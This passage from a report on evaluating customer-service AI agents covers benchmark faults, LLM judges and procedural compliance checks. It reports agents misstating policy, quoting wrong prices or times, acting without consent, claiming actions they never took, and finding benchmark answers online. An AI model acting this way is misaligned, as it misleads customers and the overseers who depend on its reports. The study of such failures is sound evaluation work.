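| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% | 5.4 | 47.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% | 5.0 | 40.0% |

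Leaving out the affected tasks would widen GPT-5's lead over Kimi from 12.5 to 16.2 points. Cao argues that the tasks can't simply be harder than the rest, because harder tasks should hurt weaker models more, and here the strongest model lost the most. The models were also less consistent on these tasks, with variance between repeated runs of a task 1.62 times as high as on the rest.

GPT-5's penalty of 32.4 points is quite uncertain. Cao's method of resampling individual runs gives a margin of about ±19 points, but allowing for clustering by task widens it to roughly ±30, so the true penalty could be close to zero or as high as 60. The way tasks were selected also lowers the average, because a task that every model passed every time could not count as affected. Seven of Kimi's 16 failures on these tasks came from tool errors or missing data rather than ambiguity.

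Individual traces are stronger evidence than the averages. In task 27, Ethan Martin complains about a delayed flight. The policy lets the agent offer a certificate worth $50 per passenger "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation." The gold outcome is a $150 certificate for three passengers and no change to the reservation. In one run, GPT-5 treated a change as a prerequisite, so it changed the flights and then issued a $150 certificate. The run included every gold action but failed because the new flights made the database different from the target. None of the 12 runs of this task passed.

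### Why the shop's tasks escaped

Both of the shop's loopholes are real gaps in its written policy. The agent can call the tools for changing an order only once per order, but the policy doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts, or whether a customer can later cancel or return an order that the agent has changed. Neither gap affected a score, because the software's behavior resolves both. Changing an order moves it out of "pending" status, and the software then rejects any further writes to it.

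An airline reservation keeps its status after a change, so the agent can take the next step of a workaround. The airline's tools also have fewer checks on what an agent submits than the shop's tools do, 18 compared with 32.

Cao argues that loopholes distort scores when a policy is too complicated for the tools to enforce. This fits the facts, but two settings aren't enough to establish it, because the airline has both the more complicated policy (24 conditional clauses against 13) and the more permissive tools. Either difference alone might explain the result. Separating them would take more settings or an experiment that changes one factor at a time. For example, a tester could keep the airline's policy unchanged, add a check that blocks flight changes on any ticket originally sold as basic economy, and see whether the models' results become more consistent.

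A company can add such checks without waiting for that experiment. To program a check, someone has to choose one reading of the rule, which removes the ambiguity for customers as well as for the test.

### What τ³-bench repaired

For τ³-bench, Barres and colleagues list more than 75 task fixes across the airline, retail and banking settings. They credit an analysis in *SABER*, by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025), of where agents' actions departed from the gold actions. On airline tasks, each additional deviation in the number of writes cut the odds of success by 55% to 92%, depending on the model. Deviations in writes were the decisive predictor of failure, as one would expect when the test compares databases. A mistaken write among the gold actions therefore does more damage than a mistaken read, because an agent that acts correctly will then almost certainly fail.

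The policies were worded identically in both versions, but Cao compared the task files and found changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that the audit had flagged. If the two groups had picked tasks independently and at random, the chance of this overlap would have been 1.6%.

The revisions mostly give the simulated customer firmer instructions. Martin now refuses to change or cancel anything, and the gold outcome no longer includes a certificate. Rossi now explicitly asks for an upgrade and then a change of flights. The customer with the family emergency now refuses any upgrade.

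Cao objects that this leaves the ambiguous clauses in place, so the author of the next task has to guess how the maintainers read them. Cao also describes the revised versions of tasks 32 and 45 as opposite answers to the same question, which seems to overstate the problem. If a customer won't accept an upgrade, even an agent that considers the workaround legitimate has to refuse the change, so the two revised tasks are compatible. The ambiguity would matter again with a customer who is willing to upgrade but hasn't thought of it. Cao suggests adding one sentence to the policy that forbids the agent to propose an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer asks for it.

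A benchmark's maintainers have some reason to leave a policy unchanged, because editing it can affect every task in the setting and make new scores harder to compare with old ones. A company testing its own agent has less reason to do so, because its policy also governs conversations with real customers, and it can't instruct them to turn down an upgrade.

### Faults that the traces exposed

Tasks can also be faulty for reasons other than policy gaps. In May 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published an audit of the original 2024 airline test, based on traces from 13 models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that gave the more capable agents particular trouble. Reading those traces helped them write instructions for two LLM judges. For each failed run, a judge decided whether the agent had followed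 the written policy, whether it had done what the customer wanted, and whether a fault in the task best explained the failure. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

The auditors found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a ticket that met none of the conditions for cancellation. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. The other eight had errors in the database or the grading, such as a date of birth in the answer key that didn't match the one the tool returned.

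It can be hard to tell a loophole from a wrong gold outcome. Kirgis and colleagues count issuing a certificate without a change or cancellation as a policy violation, and the maintainers of τ³-bench labeled it an "incorrect action." But Cao considers the rule ambiguous and the certificate defensible.

Excluding the 25 faulty tasks raised the models' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues write that the benchmark understated performance by nearly 50%, meaning that the reported figure was about half of the corrected one. The two averages imply an average pass^5 of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which made up half of the test.

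The faulty tasks may also be harder than the rest, so agents might not reach the corrected 40% pass rate on them even after repairs. And because the search started from tasks with very low pass rates, removing the faulty ones was bound to raise the average. Still, the hand checks identified a specific fault in each task. The Amazon researchers had flagged 24 tasks, 20 of them the same, and Kirgis and colleagues discovered that work only after finishing their own.

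The LLM judges were useful mainly as a first filter. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 faulty tasks, but also 12 that the researchers considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the faulty tasks and nine that the researchers considered sound. Deleting every flagged task would therefore remove many sound tasks from the test.

Traces also revealed weaknesses in agents that did not show up in the pass rate. On 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into an improper refund, credit or upgrade about four times as often.

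### Simulated customers who leave the script

Three of the eight tasks with ambiguous instructions failed partly because of what the simulated customer did. One customer confused the direction of the flight, another booked a new flight, and a third cancelled a reservation instead of asking for a certificate. In each case the agent may have served the customer well and still left the database in the wrong state. A simulated customer can also err in the agent's favor, for instance by giving up before the agent has to refuse twice.

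There is some evidence that the choice of simulator matters, because some keep to their scripts better than others. *Testing the Testers* (Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial platforms that make test calls to voice agents, using a customer-support agent for a financial-services company. People listened to pairs of conversations and judged which one better followed the planned scenario. The researchers turned these choices into scores of 63.7 for Evalion, 49.1 for Coval and 37.2 for Cekura. The scores only rank the platforms against each other, so they don't show how often any simulator departed from its script. Three of the five authors work for Evalion.

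A team can estimate that rate for its own test by reading a sample of conversations and marking each one in which the customer departed from the instructions. It helps to separately count the departures that changed the result, because a customer who is just chattier than planned does little harm.

### Faults that raise scores

The errors described so far mostly make agents look worse than they are. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found some that make them look better. The researchers ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for 21,730 runs, and used language models to search part of the traces. One of the agents supplied with the original τ-bench had worked examples in its instructions, some of which were tasks from the test. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results. On AssistantBench, a test of web research,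 agents in eight cases found the benchmark's reference answers online.

The traces also showed obstacles in the test environments. On three benchmarks for web research and scientific computing, agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Those tasks are worth checking, though some of the agents might have failed anyway. Other failures were the agents' own mistakes and would have been serious in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card.

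### Repairing a test set

Together, these studies support a procedure that a company can apply to its own scenarios.

1. **Read the policy before writing gold outcomes.** Apply Cao's four checks to every clause and take the gaps to whoever owns the policy, since an engineer writing tests has no authority to decide what the airline allows. Put the answers into the policy itself and, where possible, into the tools.

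2. **Check each task independently.** Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would separately reach the same verdict, plus a reference solution that passes every grader, to prove that the task is solvable. The gold writes need the most care.

3. **Run several models and read the suspicious traces.** Good candidates are tasks that nobody passes, tasks on which stronger models do worse, and tasks whose results keep changing. Anthropic treats a 0% pass rate over many runs as a likely sign of a broken task. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, until a researcher found faults that included a grader rejecting "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With these repaired and a less restrictive setup for the agent, the score was 95%.

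4. **Read some of the passes too.** An audit that examines only failures will find only the errors that lower scores, so each round of repairs will make the agent look better. A sample of passing runs can reveal leaked answers, lenient customers and gold outcomes that reward a violation.

5. **Repair each fault where it arose.** A vague clause needs a change to the policy, a wrong gold outcome needs a new one, and a customer who strays needs clearer instructions and a fresh run. If the company wants to leave a decision to the agent's discretion, the test should accept every outcome that the policy allows. When the agent was simply wrong, the task should stay as it is.

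6. **Recheck related tasks and rerun the old agent.** After a clause changes, someone has to review every scenario that depends on it. The previous version of the agent should then take the repaired test, because otherwise a higher score could come from the agent or from the repairs.

Excluding faulty tasks is quicker than repairing them. Princeton's leaderboard page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* offers a version with 26 of the original 50 tasks. Excluding tasks is reasonable for comparing models, but a company that drops its disputed scenarios stops testing the requests on which its policy is least clear. The company can keep running those scenarios and report their results separately until it can repair them.

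## Customer-service agents that succeed while breaking rules

Even when every gold outcome is correct, a test that compares databases will pass an agent that broke a rule but reached the right result. In one run of the Raj Sanchez task, Kimi-K2-Thinking opened three of the customer's five reservations and mistook a trip from Newark to Orlando for the one from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. It then transferred Sanchez to a human with a summary of the wrong booking, and the run passed because the database hadn't changed.

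The example comes from the March 2026 paper *Beyond Task Completion*, by Cao and two colleagues at Amadeus. They call runs like this "corrupt successes" and built a method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, to count them.

### Four checks on what an agent does and says

The method checks the agent's actions and its messages to the customer against the written policy and the information the tools returned. The examples below all come from airline runs that passed the benchmark.

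| Check | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Did the agent's actions follow the policy? | A customer wanted a refund on a travel certificate. The tool rejected it, and Kimi used a gift card without asking, although the policy requires explicit consent. |
| Policy faithfulness | Were its statements about the policy true? | Kimi told a customer about a "48-hour free cancellation window." The policy allows 24 hours. |
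| Execution consistency | Did the actions it claimed or promised take place? | A customer agreed to a transfer to a human, and Mistral-Large-3 never called the transfer tool. |
| Data faithfulness | Did the facts it reported match what the tools returned? | Kimi gave a departure time of 5 p.m. for a flight that the tool listed at 11 p.m. |

An agent's false statements can hurt the customer even though they don't show up in a database. A traveler who believes the flight leaves at 5 p.m. will spend six extra hours at the airport. In another run, Mistral quoted $69 for an upgrade, got the customer's consent, and charged $209. The final database was correct because the customer had asked for that upgrade and the system had set the price.

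GPT-5 read a customer's profile that listed a regular membership, but the customer kept claiming to have Gold status. GPT-5 then wrote "Gold member" in its note to the human taking over, who might well have granted Gold compensation because of it.

The simulator caused some failures of execution consistency. In several runs, the simulated customer said yes and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act.

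### Counting a violation as a failure

The runs came from the experiment described earlier, in which GPT-5, Kimi and Mistral attempted each airline and retail task four times. GPT-5 also served as the judge. It read the policy, the answer key and the whole transcript, and gave a yes or no on each of the four checks. It gave two more verdicts, on whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and whether it answered the customer's questions. The researchers then multiplied the results:

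gated success = benchmark success × policy compliance × policy faithfulness × execution consistency × data faithfulness × customer's wishes × customer's questions

Each factor is 0 or 1, so one violation turns a success into a failure.

| Agent and setting | Success rate | Gated success rate | Successes with a violation | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
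| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained a hidden violation, and pass^4 fell to between 2% and 24%. The checks also changed the ranking on retail tasks, where Mistral led Kimi by seven points before them and trailed by 11 afterward.

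The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and agreed with it in 94% to 95% of cases. Its false alarms included treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different. Because the researchers read only flagged runs, they could not find violations that the judge had missed. GPT-5 was also grading its own runs along with its competitors', and a different judge might have assessed compliance differently. Some verdicts also depend on how one reads the airline's ambiguous clauses. But the individual cases are clear enough, and the gap between GPT-5 and Mistral is too large for these problems to explain easily.

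Newer models break fewer rules, at least when fewer kinds of violation are counted. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 one attempt at each of the 50 airline tasks. It completed 64% of them, and 52% without a violation, so about a fifth of its successes involved a violation. The researchers counted only violations of formal rules about tool calls, so a wrong departure time in a message would not have counted.

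### Extracting the rules with AgentPex

A judge that reads a long policy and a long transcript together can easily overlook a rule. AgentPex, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, therefore writes out the rules first. It works in four steps:

1. It converts the trace to a standard form that contains the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools, and the messages in order.
2. A language model extracts the rules, with a separate request for each kind: what the agent may say, the order in which it must act, which tool calls may never follow each other, and what each tool accepts as input. The prompts tell the model to take only rules that the text states outright. For the airline, this produced 68 rules about what the agent says and 36 about order.
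3. From the customer's request, the model predicts a plan and the final state that a good run would reach.
4. For each kind of rule, an LLM judge makes a checklist, finds the relevant messages, sorts any violations by severity and gives a score from 0 to 100.

The overall score is a weighted average of these scores, but it can't exceed the lowest score on any check that AgentPex treats as critical. An agent that scores 100 on everything except one critical check, where it scores 40, gets 40 overall. Judging a trace cost about two cents and took a little over two minutes.

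AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect benchmark score (83%). In one, a customer with seven reservations suspected that some were duplicates, and the agent correctly cancelled two. AgentPex flagged the agent for offering an opinion (the itinerary "now makes more sense"), putting text and a tool call in the same message, and not looking up the reservations again after cancelling. The first two findings are based on written rules, but the third is based on a plan that a language model predicted, which is a weaker reason to call something a violation.

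The total number of violations is a poor measure of how serious they are. Of the 723 violations the researchers counted, 449 were messages that combined text with a tool call. OpenAI's o4-mini never did this, but it changed an account seven times without verifying the customer's identity. A company choosing a model would care much more about those unverified changes than about the combined messages.

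Sharma and colleagues checked small samples by hand. All 13 violations they examined were real, and nine of the ten extracted rules they checked were accurate. The other rule had lost a condition, and a rule without its "unless" will flag actions that the policy permits. The same rule can also appear in two of the lists, so that one mistake counts twice.

### Near-misses

A customer asks to cancel a reservation and mentions having booked it that morning. The agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the policy allowed the cancellation and the database is correct. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "near-miss" for cases like this, where the agent changes the database without a lookup that the policy requires, but the result is still correct.

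Their method builds on ToolGuard, software that turns a written policy into short programs that run before each write. The program for cancellations, for example, looks up the reservation and tests whether it is less than 24 hours old. To find near-misses in a finished trace, the researchers replay the program for every write. For each piece of information the program uses, they look for an earlier read that returned it. Any equivalent read counts, so the agent can learn the cabin class from the reservation itself or from a list of the customer's bookings, but a statement by the customer does not count. If any of the information lacks such a read, the write was uninformed. A run with an uninformed write that still reached the gold outcome is a near-miss.

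Six models attempted a corrected version of the 50 airline tasks four times each. Near-misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs that contained a write. The step agents skipped most often was checking a flight's status before moving a passenger onto it.

The detector also needs testing. One of the researchers labeled about 400 runs by hand. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 found every near-miss in those runs without a false alarm. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near-miss, but most of its alarms were false.

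A near-miss rate measures whether the agent looked at the information, but not whether it used it. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow long written procedures, found that some agents using newer models ran a required check and then ignored the result, while others skipped the check and carried on as if it had succeeded. In one case, a lab result was a day too old to use, and the collection date was in the file's name.

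### What to divide by

Suppose an airline reviews 100 conversations. In 60, the customer only asks a question. In each of the other 40, the agent makes one change to a booking. Four rules apply to every change: the agent must look up the booking, check the flight's status, list the details, and get the customer's approval. In ten of these 40 conversations, the agent skips the status check but follows the other three rules.

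| Denominator | Compliant | Total | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Rule applications | 150 | 160 | 94% |
| Writes | 30 | 40 | 75% |

The rate per run estimates the share of conversations without a violation. The rate per write is better for judging how safe it is to let the agent change bookings, because it excludes conversations in which the agent changes nothing. The rate per rule application is most useful when broken down by rule. Here it would be 75% for the status check and 100% for the other three, so engineers would know to fix the status check.

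The 60 conversations without a change can inflate the score. If the software marks each rule as kept unless it finds a violation, the airline gets 390 out of 400, or 97.5%, but 240 of those passes are for rules that did not apply. Another 100 customers with simple questions would raise the score to almost 99% without any improvement in the agent, and an agent that refused every change would score 100%.

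Formal rules make this mistake easy. One rule that he and his colleagues wrote requires a check, before every cancellation, that the customer hasn't already flown. A run without cancellations satisfies this rule automatically. That is fine for software that blocks forbidden calls, but it makes a compliance rate misleading. In their tests, Gemini 3 Flash had no violations in 90% of retail tasks but completed only 38% of them. A checker therefore needs a separate verdict for "did not apply," and the report should give the number of times each rule applied, because the compliance rate of a rule that never applied is unknown.

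Changing the denominator can also change which model looks best. GPT5-chat had near-misses in 17 runs, which is 8.5% of all 200 runs but 17.3% of the 98 that contained a write. Qwen2.5-72b had near-misses in 8.4% of its runs with writes, the lowest share of the six models. But it made writes in 144 runs, often when it shouldn't have, and those needless writes enlarged the denominator. Only about 78 of its runs succeeded, and 12 of those (15%) were near-misses. Rabinovich and colleagues advise caution about Qwen's 8.4% figure for this reason.

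Rates per rule application also depend on how finely the policy is divided. For the airline, AgentPex extracted 104 rules about speech and order alone. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) counted 43 requirements by hand in *POLICYGUIDE*, and He and colleagues wrote 24 formulas. One violation changes the rate much more in a list of 24 than in a list of 104, so rates based on different lists aren't comparable.

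Kang and colleagues also report a real set of runs with three very different rates. A GPT-5.4 agent without safeguards made 160 attempts at the phone company's tasks. Two authors had separately listed each task's required steps in order and then reconciled their lists. The published percentages imply that 79 runs passed the benchmark and that 28 of those also followed every applicable step.

- In the passing runs, the agent satisfied 86.4% of the applicable checks.
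- It satisfied all of them in 35.4% of the passing runs (28 of 79).
- It passed the benchmark and satisfied every check in 17.5% of all runs (28 of 160).

The first two figures differ so much because small failure rates add up over a long procedure.

Counting by step can also miss violations. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes how a run can pass every individual check and still break the policy. Suppose an airline caps compensation at $500 per customer, and an agent issues one customer three certificates for $200 each. A program that compares each certificate with the cap finds nothing wrong. Rules about totals need a check on the whole run, and sometimes on the customer's earlier conversations.

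### Should the route count at all?

There is a good case for grading only the result. The customer wants the right booking, and a prescribed procedure is someone's guess about how to get it. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to coding agents, advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools because a model may take an unexpected but correct path on complex tasks. Many violations are also harmless. A company that used AgentPex's raw count of violations to decide whether to release an agent would have held back Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message.

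Better scenarios can also expose an agent that skips checks. If it cancels tickets without verifying what the customer says, the tester can add a customer who lies about the booking date, and the mistake will then show up in the database. On this view, a near-miss reveals a gap in the scenarios, and testers should write more of them. Comparing databases also takes little compute and gives the same result every time, unlike using an LLM judge.

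These are strong objections to badly designed procedural checks, but they don't show that procedure is irrelevant. A rule can require an agent to obtain information without prescribing how. Rabinovich and colleagues accept any read that returns the necessary fact, and the cancellation formula requires only that the check come before the cancellation. Google itself recommends judging whether the agent's steps solved the problem "successfully and safely," which involves more than checking the final state.

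Outcome checks can also fail agents for offering valid alternatives. In one run of the family-emergency task, GPT-5 correctly refused the refund, the new date and the insurance. It then offered to book a new ticket for $186, which the policy allows. The customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. If it had, the run would have failed, because the new reservation would have made the database differ from the target.

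Testers should add customers who lie. But this doesn't help with live traffic, which has no gold outcome for comparison, or with a false departure time, which no database records.

The best way to answer the objection about formalities is to separate mandatory rules from preferred steps. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the policy itself should mark the difference. A practical test is whether the company would object to a violation even if everything turned out well. It probably would if the agent had changed an account without verifying identity, charged more than the customer agreed to, or cancelled a ticket without checking that the policy allowed it, but probably not if the agent had only made a friendly remark about the itinerary. The policy's owner should make these decisions, as with gaps in the policy.

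Some rules are hard to classify as important or unimportant because breaking them only sometimes causes harm. The airline's agent is supposed to use a calculator tool, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes added up prices itself. It correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507, and nobody was worse off. But Mistral once told a customer that the total was $282 when the tool results implied $542. The airline could require the calculator for any amount the agent is about to charge and leave it optional elsewhere.

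Once the rules are sorted into mandatory and preferred, a run fails if the agent breaks a mandatory rule, and the company can separately track how often the agent follows the preferred steps. This avoids a weakness that *Beyond Task Completion* acknowledges in its own gate, which fails a run for a misstated rule just as it does for an overcharge. *HANDBOOK.md* also reports a more lenient score that allows one failed criterion per run, but this is a poor substitute for sorting the rules because the failed criterion could be the identity check.

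Software can enforce some of the mandatory rules directly. He et al. had the agent write a plan, used a program to check it against the rules, and blocked any tool call that would break one. With this system, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, up from 52%. The software blocks the same violations that the researchers count, so their absence is unsurprising. But the higher success rate suggests that enforcing rules need not make an agent less useful, although the cost per task rose from about 32 to 80 cents.

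Kang and colleagues list 43 airline requirements. Software can check 14 of them from the contents of the tool call alone. The other 29 are harder to enforce because they depend on the earlier conversation, what a lookup returned, or the order of events. For example, a program can confirm that the customer replied before the agent charged the card, but someone still has to decide whether a reply such as "sure, I guess" counts as an explicit yes.

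## One set of 2,160 runs, four evaluators

When software can't check a rule, companies usually have an LLM judge read the trace. In November 2026, Im tested whether a judge's verdict can replace a comparison with the gold outcome. In the Raj Sanchez task, a judge passed the forbidden cancellation mentioned earlier. To find out how common such cases are, Im generated 2,160 runs of τ²-bench tasks and scored each in four ways.

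### The runs and the evaluators

Im used all 50 airline tasks and 40 of the shop's. Two OpenAI models from April 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted each task three times under each of four safeguard settings, which makes 90 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 2,160 runs. The four evaluators had different information:

- The gold comparison is τ²-bench's own score, which checks the final database and any required actions.
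- The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls and answers pass or fail. It scores each run twice, and a split verdict counts as a pass.
- The policy-aware judge is the same model with the same prompt, plus the policy document.
- The write rule, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, uses no language model. It asks only whether the task expected a write and whether one occurred.

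| | A write occurred | No write occurred |
|---|---|---|
| The task expects a write | Correct action (pass) | Missed action (fail) |
| The task expects no write | Forbidden write (fail) | Correct refusal (pass) |

The rule ignores what the agent wrote. An agent that books the wrong flight passes, as long as the task called for a booking.

Im and a colleague also labeled 120 of the runs separately. For each run, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether its decision to write or not was correct. They saw the policy, the transcript and the writes, but not the gold outcome or any evaluator's verdict. Im chose the sample partly by how the evaluators had disagreed, then weighted the results to represent all 2,160 runs.

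### Reliability and validity

The judge gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of runs, but it matched the gold comparison on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed the gold comparison and failed just 17 of the runs that passed it, which implies that it passed about 96% of all runs. A judge that passed every run would have matched the gold comparison on 53%.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this kind of coincidence:

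κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The gold comparison passed 53.4% of runs and the judge passed 95.6%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 51.0% of runs and both fail 2.1%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.531. Kappa is then (0.562 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531), or about 0.07. The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.8 for the judge's agreement with itself.

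The judge is therefore reliable, meaning it gives the same result when repeated. Repetition can't establish that it is valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure, because a judge that passed every run regardless of quality would be perfectly reliable.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found the same combination in judges that compare two written answers. Qwen 3 8B gave highly repeatable verdicts, but it chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Taking a majority vote over several runs of such a judge would not remove this bias.

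The human labels are a better test of the judge than the gold comparison. Gold outcomes can be wrong too, so a mismatch with them doesn't prove that the judge is wrong.

### What the reviewers found

The table gives each evaluator's agreement with the reviewers. The judges in the table read full transcripts. Im ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, only on the 120 labeled runs.

| Evaluator | Request handled correctly | Right decision on writing | Policy compliance | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
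|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold comparison | 81.8% | 75.8% | 65.3% | 0 | 9 |
| Write rule | 76.6% | 70.8% | 59.5% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 58.1% | 68.0% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 59.8% | 67.1% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 67.3% | 59.9% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 55.7% | 46.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 55.6% | 68.8% | 11 | 0 |

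The GPT-4.1 mini judges did little better than answering "yes" every time. Even with full transcripts, the judge passed 10 of the 11 forbidden writes. It passed all 11 with shortened transcripts. Im had shortened long tool results and transcripts in the main experiment to save space, which might have hidden evidence from the judge. GPT-4.1 passed 9, or 10 when it had the policy.

The write rule's perfect score on these 11 runs follows from how they were selected. Im counted a run among the 11 only if the reviewers rejected the agent's decision and a write had occurred where the task expected none. The rule flags every such write, so it could not have missed any of the 11.

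A fairer test is the larger group of 53 runs in which the reviewers disagreed with the agent's decision on writing. The gold comparison failed 40 of them, Sol 34, the write rule 24, and the GPT-4.1 mini judges six to nine each. Most of the runs the rule missed contained an expected write with the wrong content or timing. Sol found more bad decisions than the rule, but it also failed 11 of the 55 fully correct runs, while the rule failed two.

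When given the policy, Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes but marked 40 of the 55 fully correct runs as failures. A company using it as a release gate would reject an agent that mostly did its job. Sol may have been penalizing procedural slips that the reviewers forgave. Sharma and colleagues found that such slips are common even in runs with a perfect benchmark score, so some of those 40 verdicts may be defensible under a stricter reading of the policy.

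### Why policy compliance was so hard to score

Always answering "compliant" matched the reviewers' policy compliance labels 68.8% of the time, more often than any evaluator did. This may be due as much to the labels as to the evaluators, because the two reviewers often disagreed.

In the first round, the annotators gave the same compliance label to 65.0% of runs, with a kappa of 0.317. They then met and agreed that a run complies if its final state complies, even if the agent made a mistake and corrected it. After separately relabeling all 120 runs, they gave the same label to 74.2%, but kappa fell to 0.306.

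Kappa fell because both reviewers now answered "compliant" more often, raising the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. The second-round calculation is (0.742 − 0.628) / (1 − 0.628) = 0.306. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "compliant" answers. This estimate shrinks as one answer becomes dominant, and AC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.595. Agreement on the same labels can therefore look weak or moderate depending on the statistic, so it is best to report raw agreement and the share of each answer along with kappa.

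The reviewers agreed more on whether the agent had handled the request correctly (kappa 0.686) and on whether it was right to write (0.477). They met to settle their remaining disagreements, which affected 62 of the 120 runs. An evaluator could lose points on compliance for an answer that one reviewer had originally given, so the evaluators are not ranked on this question.

Overall agreement is also a poor way to compare the evaluators. Answering "compliant" every time scores 68.8% without catching any violations. An evaluator that caught half the violations but raised some false alarms might score lower and still be much more useful. Teams should separately report the share of violations caught and the share of compliant runs wrongly failed.

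Under the reviewers' criterion, a near-miss would count as compliant, because its final state is correct even though the agent skipped the lookup. "Compliance" here therefore differs from the procedural compliance that AgentPex measures. Im recommends turning each policy clause into a check on trace events and separating out the clauses that need interpretation.

### Safeguards that worked from an incomplete summary

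The experiment also tested whether safeguards prevent forbidden writes, using four settings. The first had no safeguards. In the second, GPT-4.1 mini checked the evidence before each write, but the write went ahead whatever the verdict. In the third, the agent received any objection and could revise the write up to twice, after which the last version went ahead. In the fourth, the system blocked any write that still failed the check and ended the run with a handoff to a human.

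Without safeguards, 60 of 540 runs (11.1%) contained a forbidden write, all but two of them in the airline setting. Im compared these runs with those under the strictest setting and found no significant reduction in forbidden writes. The most promising result was for GPT-4.1 mini on airline tasks, where a forbidden write occurred only without the safeguards in 11 matched pairs of runs and only with them in four.

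Judged by the write rule, GPT-4.1 did worse in the shop with the safeguards, but the difference could be due to chance. Seventeen runs that had succeeded without the safeguards failed with them, and four changed the other way. If the safeguards had no effect, a single test would show a difference at least this large about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). But Im ran eight such tests, and the chance that at least one of eight independent tests would reach that level is about one in five. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.24.

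Traces of two failed runs in the shop suggest a cause. The checking model received a summary of the conversation containing the first 800 characters of each of the last 20 messages. If the summary exceeded 6,000 characters, the software kept only the last eight messages. In one run, the agent tried to make a legitimate change to an order. The order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, so the summary left it out. The checking model rejected the change five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was pending. In the other run, the summary left out the step in which the customer had proved their identity.

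About 59% of the shop's tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% of the airline's, which fits the shop's worse results. But Im did not repair the summary and rerun the tests, so we don't know how much of the pattern this fault explains. The full record contained the missing facts in both cases, so a perfect trace-completeness score would not have revealed the problem. A team that uses a model to check an agent's writes should also inspect what that model receives.

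The system that He and colleagues built did prevent violations, so this result doesn't show that safeguards in general fail. Their system checks tool calls against formal rules instead of asking a model to read a summary.

### How far the results apply

The agents were older models, and newer ones may make fewer forbidden writes. All the agents and judges came from one company. The labeled sample is small, and both reviewers, including Im, worked for the same employer. Sol scored 2.9 points below the write rule at judging whether the agent had handled the request correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 14 points below to 8 above, so the data can't show whether the two are equally good.

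The write rule also has the advantage of being given information it would often lack in real use, namely whether a task should lead to a write. In a refusal task, this amounts to being given the answer, which the judge had to work out. Im suggests that a company could specify in advance whether each type of request should lead to a write. This would work for baggage questions, which should never change a booking. But some cancellation requests are allowed and others aren't, so the company would need a program that looks up the ticket and applies the policy.

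### When judges miss errors

Newer agents can mislead judges too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzed 9,876 public τ²-bench runs by models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund.

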